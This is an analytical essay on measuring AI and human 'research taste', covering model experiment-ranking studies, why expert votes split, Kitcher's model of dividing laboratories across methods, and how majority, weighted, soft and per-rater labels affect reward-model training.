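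For each experiment, the model stated a measurable result in advance, such as a difference of more than five points, and estimated its probability. It also ranked the five experiments in each set by how worth pursuing they were. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and delivered results for 412. Three models acting as auditors read the results and ranked each set by research value.

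The proposing model's first choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But that was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the model had written down first (confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of sets.

The models may still have judgment, since some of it could already affect which experiment they write first. Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually thought of only one plan, checked it in their heads and went ahead. An expert's first idea can be so good that ranking the alternatives adds little. But the models' first ideas were mostly obvious. In 61% of sets, the experiment written first also appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had made from the paper alone, compared with 35% for the one written fifth.

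The auditors shared some of these preferences, ranking obvious follow-ups higher and favoring sound experiments in which the predicted result had occurred. The predicted result occurred in 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices, so the 38% may partly reflect a shared preference for safe experiments. The first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

All the labels in this study come from models. The three auditors agreed moderately about research value (pairwise kappas of 0.56 to 0.69) but poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan (0.09 to 0.32). Two of the auditors were also among the six models under test. In one check, the auditors found 8 of 10 planted defects and raised no false alarms on the ten originals. They judged value in hindsight, after seeing the results. Without human judges, the study can't show whether an expert would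 have picked the same favorites, or better ones.

The models' forecasts suggest that they had little private knowledge of their own experiments. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, did about equally well. The proposing model had also read related papers and code, which gave it no measurable advantage. A human expert who had worked on the project for months might well have an advantage. To test this, researchers could forecast the results of their own planned experiments, and colleagues could forecast the same results from the written plans.

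### Experiments whose value is what they teach

In *rTaste*, reviewers found that half of the sound experiments whose predicted result did not occur still gave informative evidence, usually against the hypothesis. A fifth of the sound experiments whose predicted result did occur were inconclusive. Whether an experiment counts as a success can also depend on the threshold in its prediction. Four sets included a test of the same question, and the reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three of the tests predicted a difference of at least 5 points and succeeded, while the fourth predicted 8 and failed.

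The other tests depend even more on a score. Wen and colleagues compared finished methods on benchmarks, and Foster and colleagues used a preference model to choose among programs that would each receive a score. Neither the repeat nor the data check is a new method or program, so these tests couldn't measure the value of either one in ruling out an explanation.

TasteVal does allow such experiments. Researchers can ask for data analysis or repeated runs, but these count only if they lead to a better final score within the 40 hours, so findings useful only for another project get no credit. The tasks also seem to reward skillful recombination more than new ideas. A model classified the human experts' final submissions by originality and found that 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed a component. It found no newly invented part in any final submission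 by humans or models.

Choosing appears to be harder without a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all scores from the researcher on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. Most research is closer to this hidden-score version, because the team doesn't get a reliable score after each experiment.

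Developers need expert labels most where results are slow or ambiguous, but by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, expert intuition is least likely to be reliable there. Where results arrive quickly and are easy to measure, experts have had a chance to develop sound intuition, but developers can often train on the results themselves.

A developer could measure how useful an experiment's result is by copying a project at the moment of decision. For the run that scored 68, ten copies of an agent would start with the result of the data check, ten with the result of the repeat and ten with no new result. The developer would then compare how long each group took to find the fault, including the time its experiment took. The test would need dozens of projects with a realistic mix of faults, because in a single project the fault might happen to be in the data, which would favor the data check. A full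 40-hour TasteVal run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so 30 runs on each of 50 projects would cost about $420,000 at that price. That is too expensive for labeling every step, but it might be affordable for checking a sample of the experts' labels.

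## What a label means when experts disagree

Suppose 100 experts study the run that scored 68, and 62 would repeat it while 38 would check the data first. A developer who records "repeat" as the label discards 38 opinions. Whether that is a loss, and which label is best, depends on why the experts disagreed. The 38 may have misread the log, known something their colleagues didn't, or wanted something else from the next experiment. They may also have chosen a step that is useful partly because most of their colleagues would choose another.

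### Four explanations for a split vote

If random error explains the split, one step was the better bet and some experts missed it. The best evidence for this explanation is that researchers contradict themselves, as those at Duke University did when they scored the same idea twice. In that case, averaging more scores gives a better answer.

Experts can also disagree because they know different things. Checkhov wanted to adjust the clamp and run again, while the Glasgow physicists were tempted to accept the reading. He had seen sapphire ring for much longer than the reading showed and they had not, so each side was making a reasonable forecast from its own experience. When experts' experience differs like this, one who disagrees with all the others can still be right.

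Experts with the same skill and the same facts may still want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. Two of them chose differently on some of the same pairs, and the team attributes such differences to how researchers weigh qualities like novelty and generality. The two may also have known different things, but if their aims really differ, neither is mistaken. In our example, an expert who wants the quickest repair and one who wants to learn whether the new components work could both be choosing well.

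Finally, a step can be worth choosing because other people are choosing something else. In the competition project, dividing the participants among several designs would give a better estimate than putting them all into one. A team that picks the second most popular design may therefore contribute more than a team that repeats the favorite, even if everyone agrees the favorite is slightly better.

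### Why the agreement rate can't separate them

The safety researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is what we would expect if every pair of proposals had a right answer and each researcher independently found it 62% of the time. We would expect the same rate if there were no right answer and, for every pair, 62% of experts firmly preferred one proposal and 38% firmly preferred the other. Two experts picked at random would then agree whenever both belonged to the larger group or both to the smaller one. Kappa is the same in both cases.

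Recruiting more experts doesn't show why they disagree. In a poll of 101 experts, an option with 62% support would win about 99% of the time whether they are making independent errors about a fact or have firm preferences. The winner is almost certainly correct in the first case, but in the second it is only the more common preference.

### Asking again, sharing information and checking results

Asking the same experts twice does separate these two cases. Experts who are each right 62% of the time by luck would repeat their own answers on only 53% of pairs, while experts with firm preferences would repeat all of them. Real experts fall in between. If p is the chance that a particular expert picks a particular option, and the expert's two answers are independent, then

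self-agreement − agreement with others = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p among experts, averaged over the pairs. The medicinal chemists in the 2023 trial rounds agreed with themselves 10 to 14 percentage points more often than with each other. By this formula, a chemist's chance of picking a given compound typically differed from the group's average by 22 to 26 points. Some of that gap could come from remembering earlier answers.

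But an expert can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who always blames the seed will repeat her answer whether it comes from a false belief, a private observation or a real difference in aims, so the test rules out only random error.

Sharing information can help with the rest. Two experts who disagree because only one knows about a corrupted file should converge once both know, but experts with different aims should still disagree. Overall agreement among the safety researchers was still about half after their discussions, and co-authors of the same conference papers still rank them differently about a third of the time, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an hour of discussion covered 15 proposals, and people can also converge because one of them argues better. A cleaner test would give both experts the same written facts and ask them to vote again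 separately.

The third test is to run the experiments. Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two methods had scored higher. The right answer doesn't depend on the experts' aims, so their near-chance score must reflect error or ignorance. Results are less decisive when the question is as vague as whether competition affects moral behavior. If the data check finds the fault sooner than the repeat, that doesn't show that the expert who mainly wanted to learn about the new components was wrong.

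None of the studies applied all three tests to the same judgments, so nobody can say how much expert disagreement each explanation accounts for. The chemists' repeated answers show that some disagreement lasts, but they can't show whether it comes from experience, aims or persistent mistakes.

### When splitting researchers beats unanimity

Thomas Kuhn defended scientific disagreement in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977). He listed five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can share all five values and still choose different theories, because the values are imprecise and often conflict. In the 18th century, for example, the oxygen theory explained weight changes in chemical reactions. The older theory, which held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals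 resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had no formula for deciding which explanation mattered more.

Kuhn thought science was better off without such a formula. If every scientist applied the same rule, they would all switch theories at once. Everyone would pursue ideas that soon fail if the rule favored new theories, and nobody would develop a new theory until it was convincing if the rule were cautious. When scientists weigh the values differently, some take up the new theory early while others keep improving the old one, which spreads the community's risk.

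Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, credits Kuhn with posing this problem and gives it a mathematical form. Unlike Kuhn, he assumes for simplicity that everyone agrees on which option is better. He imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. In one version of his model, the chance that method i succeeds when n laboratories use it is

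Pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches that limit as laboratories are added. Each additional laboratory raises the chance by less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

Suppose there are ten laboratories, k is 0.3, and the chance of success is limited to 50% for method A and 30% for method B. A laboratory working alone would have a 13% chance of success with A and 8% with B, so every expert who compares the methods without considering the other laboratories should prefer A.

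| Laboratories using A | Laboratories using B | Chance that someone succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |
| 0 | 10 | 29% |

If everyone follows the correct judgment that A is better, the community gives up 15 percentage points. With these numbers, moving the first laboratory to B helps unless A is about 15 times as promising as B. The advantage of moving a laboratory depends on diminishing returns. If the tenth laboratory using A added as much as the first, all ten should use A.

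Kitcher argues that ambition can produce a good split of laboratories between two methods, A and B. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and every laboratory using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all ten laboratories use A, each has about a 4.8% chance of the prize. One that moves to B raises its chance to 7.8%. Others follow until seven use A and three use B. No laboratory then gains by moving, and the community's chance of success is only a percentage point below the best possible. This can fail when a method needs several laboratories before it yields anything, because the first laboratory to move gains nothing. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may solve that problem.

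On his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes a reply, written with Ryan Muldoon, arguing that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behavior qualitatively. The assumptions are that scientists know how their colleagues are distributed across methods and how likely each method is to succeed. Real scientists often know neither. Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection and answered that exact probabilities idealize scientists' rough sense that too many people are using a method, much as philosophers idealize judgments about how well evidence supports a theory.

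The reply is a good objection to the claim that self-interest reliably produces the right split, but it doesn't change the table. A community can also get most of the benefit without coordination. If each of the ten laboratories independently has a 62% chance of preferring A, because tastes differ, the average chance that someone succeeds is 61%. This is close to Kuhn's suggestion that differences in judgment are enough to spread the risk.

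What a label means depends on the question the labelers answered. In this example, an expert would be wrong to say that B is more likely to succeed, but right to say that the next laboratory should use B because nine already use A. Raters in the studies generally didn't know what other researchers would do next, so they weren't deliberately spreading risk with their votes. Any benefit from the variety in their votes would have been accidental, as it is in Kuhn's account. But a developer who trains a model on the label "A is better" and runs ten copies of it gets the outcome in the first row of the table.

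### Matching the label to the disagreement

A developer with 100 votes can combine them in several ways, and each makes an assumption about why the experts disagreed.

| Cause of the split | Evidence for it | Suitable treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random error about a fact | Experts contradict their own earlier answers | Majority vote, or votes weighted by accuracy |
| Different information | Votes converge once everyone has the same facts | Share the facts, then vote again |
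| Different aims | Votes stay split after experts share the facts | State the aim, or model each rater separately |
| Useful variety | Experts accept other choices and would switch if too many people made theirs | A set of acceptable steps |

A majority vote works well when errors are independent. If 11 raters are each right 62% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time. With three raters, a 62/38 split would make the less popular option the label on about 32% of items. More raters won't correct a shared error, such as the preference for mathematically complex methods that misled the experts in Wen and colleagues' study.

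*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) requires at least three raters and at least 60% agreement on each item, to keep only reliable majorities. But when three raters choose between two options, at least two of them always agree, so the rule excludes nothing unless raters can also give a third answer, such as a tie. If all three had to agree, a 62/38 split among experts would keep 29% of the pairs, and the less popular option would still win about a fifth of those.

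Some raters may be more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy without knowing the right answers. It begins with a guess at each answer, based on the votes. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers, a rater who is right with probability a gets a weight of

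ln(a / (1 − a))

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 80% rater therefore slightly outweighs three 60% raters, whose combined weight is 1.22.

This is a good method when every item has a right answer and raters' errors are independent. It can be badly misleading when raters have different aims, because it infers their accuracy only from their votes. If 62 experts care about speed and 38 care about understanding, the method will tend to rate the 38 as inaccurate and give their votes even less weight than a simple majority would. Scoring raters on separate items with known results would avoid some of this, but such items are expensive to produce, as the studies of experiments and their results show.

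### Keeping the split

A soft label records that the vote was 62 to 38 and leaves the disagreement unresolved. Reward models often learn from such votes through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As in MolSkill, each option has a score s, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If 62% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If the developer records only that A won and treats this as certain, training reduces −ln P(A preferred to B), which keeps falling as the gap grows. A gap of 5 fits better than 0.49, and 10 fits better still, so for this pair alone there is no best value. In practice, other comparisons and limits on training stop the gap from growing forever, but the label doesn't record that the choice was close.

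The developer can avoid the problem without storing fractions, because training on 62 separate votes for A and 38 for B also gives a gap of 0.49. Choung and colleagues similarly trained on individual chemists' choices.

A soft label doesn't guarantee that the trained model will preserve the variety. When developers use a reward model to train another model, they often add a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. In theory, a reward gap of 0.49 then multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by e^(0.49/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model starts at even odds, it ends up choosing A 62% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 0.1, even though the reward gap still reflects a close vote.

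The score gap also doesn't show why the vote was close. It is 0.49 whether a hundred experts each lean slightly towards A, or 62 firmly favour A and 38 firmly oppose it. Modelling each rater separately can distinguish these cases, given enough votes from each person.

Fan and colleagues built such models for their seven quantum researchers. A language model first scored every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, depth and generality. A shared formula then combined the scores into a preference, and the team used 15 choices from each researcher to adjust the formula for that person. They tested the result on ten more choices per researcher, giving more weight to confident ones. The full personal model scored 0.693, against 0.680 for the shared formula. Changing only the weights on the six criteria gave 0.679, so the small improvement came from added rules for particular circumstances.

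With 70 test choices, 0.013 is roughly one choice. The result gives little support to the idea that each researcher's taste is the same list of criteria with different weights, although 15 choices may be too few to estimate six weights. In a separate test with a smaller language model, the score did rise from 0.538 with no personal choices to 0.613 after 15, so personal data may help more when the shared formula is worse. Fan and colleagues also had 20 researchers browse proposals ranked by their system. The system did better than a language model that simply read each person's history, but that comparison doesn't show how it compares with the shared formula.

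A label can also be a set of acceptable steps, such as "repeat or data check, but don't double the model's size". A test would then accept either answer, but this doesn't produce a useful mix of answers, because a model that always picks the repeat also gets full marks. To spread ten copies of the model across several acceptable steps, a developer would have to score the copies as a group or tell each one what the others are doing.

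### What publication and citation records reward

Some developers learn from decisions that scientific communities have already made instead of polling experts. These records can be informative even when individual experts hardly agree. If any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.1 and their errors are independent, the averages of two groups of 50 such raters would correlate at about 0.85. Similarly, in *TasteBench*, a benchmark about the taste of food, panelists had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.077, but rankings that pooled their answers had a reliability of 0.825.

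In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) applied this idea to publishing. They reduced published articles in eight fields to short pitches containing the research question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Field experts had sorted the journals into four tiers by standing. The team trained language models to predict each article's tier from its pitch.

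In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same pitches. They rarely agreed on the exact tier beyond what chance would produce (kappa = 0.047). Alpha, calculated with partial credit for nearby tiers, was 0.307, so the experts shared some sense of which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. Their majority vote matched the journal's tier on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tied vote, compared with 25% for guessing. The best trained model matched 59.2% of all 120 pitches. In psychology, where there was no human panel, the best model reached 85.5%.

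This is good evidence that publication records contain a pattern that models can learn and a handful of experts can't reproduce, but it doesn't show that the models are better judges of ideas. The models had trained on 4,479 management pitches labeled with the kind of answer the test rewarded, while each pitch had only three expert ratings on average. The authors had also framed their articles after seeing the results, so even a pitch without results may contain hints. When the team shortened the pitches further, the smallest commercial model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The smaller model had evidently relied on details of framing.

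Gong, Li and Zhou describe the publication record as collective tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. One of their results supports his view of how quickly such knowledge goes out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 matched the labels of only 46.7% of the recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it rated about 50% too many pitches "exceptional". It applied an older standard because its training articles came from before journals became more selective.

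*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations at a much larger scale. It pairs papers from the same field and year, 720,341 pairs in all, and labels the one with clearly more citations as the better paper. After training, a model given only titles and abstracts picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7%. It also picked the paper with higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference, and the one with more online attention in 86.3% of another set. These results suggest that the model learned more than patterns peculiar to citation counts. But a paper can attract high review scores, citations and online attention because it is good or because it is fashionable, so success on all three measures doesn't show which of these the model learned to recognize.

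The team then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model to propose ideas. Other language models picked its ideas over those of the untrained version in about 80% of comparisons, but nobody carried the ideas out. Si and colleagues found that ratings of model-written ideas fell when people carried them out, so the 80% result is weak evidence of better research.

Both kinds of record favour the features that help a finished paper succeed, such as a popular topic, a persuasive framing and a result that editors consider new. They contain almost nothing about repeat runs that saved a team from pursuing a result caused by the random seed. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that models may inherit journals' biases towards incremental work and dominant approaches. *TastyBench* measures research taste by how quickly papers gain citations, and its authors suspect that this measure is flawed.

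*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish, and claims only that this measures agreement with a community's choices. A proposal that matches no published paper could still be a good direction that nobody pursued. However, when experts judged proposals without knowing their source, they rated the models' unmatched proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. In that study, at least, the models' unmatched proposals weren't mostly neglected opportunities.

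Records are also bad at encouraging useful variety. In Kitcher's example, each laboratory's expected prize shrinks as more laboratories adopt the same method, which encourages some to switch to another. A citation label has no such effect, because it reflects how one paper did when a particular number of people were working on the topic. A model trained on that label gets the same reward for proposing an idea the thousandth time as the first.

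### Which disagreements to preserve

Developers can't investigate every split vote, so they need some idea of which ones deserve attention. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement is most useful in tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on specialized knowledge, including tasks with a right answer. Choosing the next experiment is usually all three. They reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks and is otherwise noise. They also say that not every minority opinion is worth preserving, and that diversity may add little to routine tasks.

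One of their examples is an evaluator who notices a subtle privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so they see no risk, and a majority vote discards the most informed opinion. The same problem affects the expert who recommends the data check because she found corrupted files from the same source a month ago. Weighting raters by their agreement with the group would make this problem worse.

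Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend collecting reasons as well as verdicts, and letting people respond to each other. A reason can show that a dissenter has evidence the others lack, or that she has misunderstood the question. When several people reach the same conclusion from different evidence, their agreement deserves more confidence than if they had all used the same argument. The case for this advice comes mainly from philosophy and research on groups, and the studies of researchers only partly support it. Some medicinal chemists didn't know what drove their choices, and discussion raised agreement only among the safety researchers who were most confident. Reasons are probably most useful when they include something others can check, such as a line in the log or an earlier failure.

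Disagreement also helps show how far to trust the label. If a dataset contains only the winning answer, later users can't tell a 62/38 split from a unanimous vote. Fazelpour and Fleisher support keeping each rater's answer and documenting how the developer chose the raters and set up the task. For research steps, the record should also include the date, the question the experts answered and what they knew about the project. If three of the 38 experts who preferred the data check mentioned corrupted files from the same source, the team should look at those files first, even though the other 35 gave no particular reason and 62 experts voted for the repeat.
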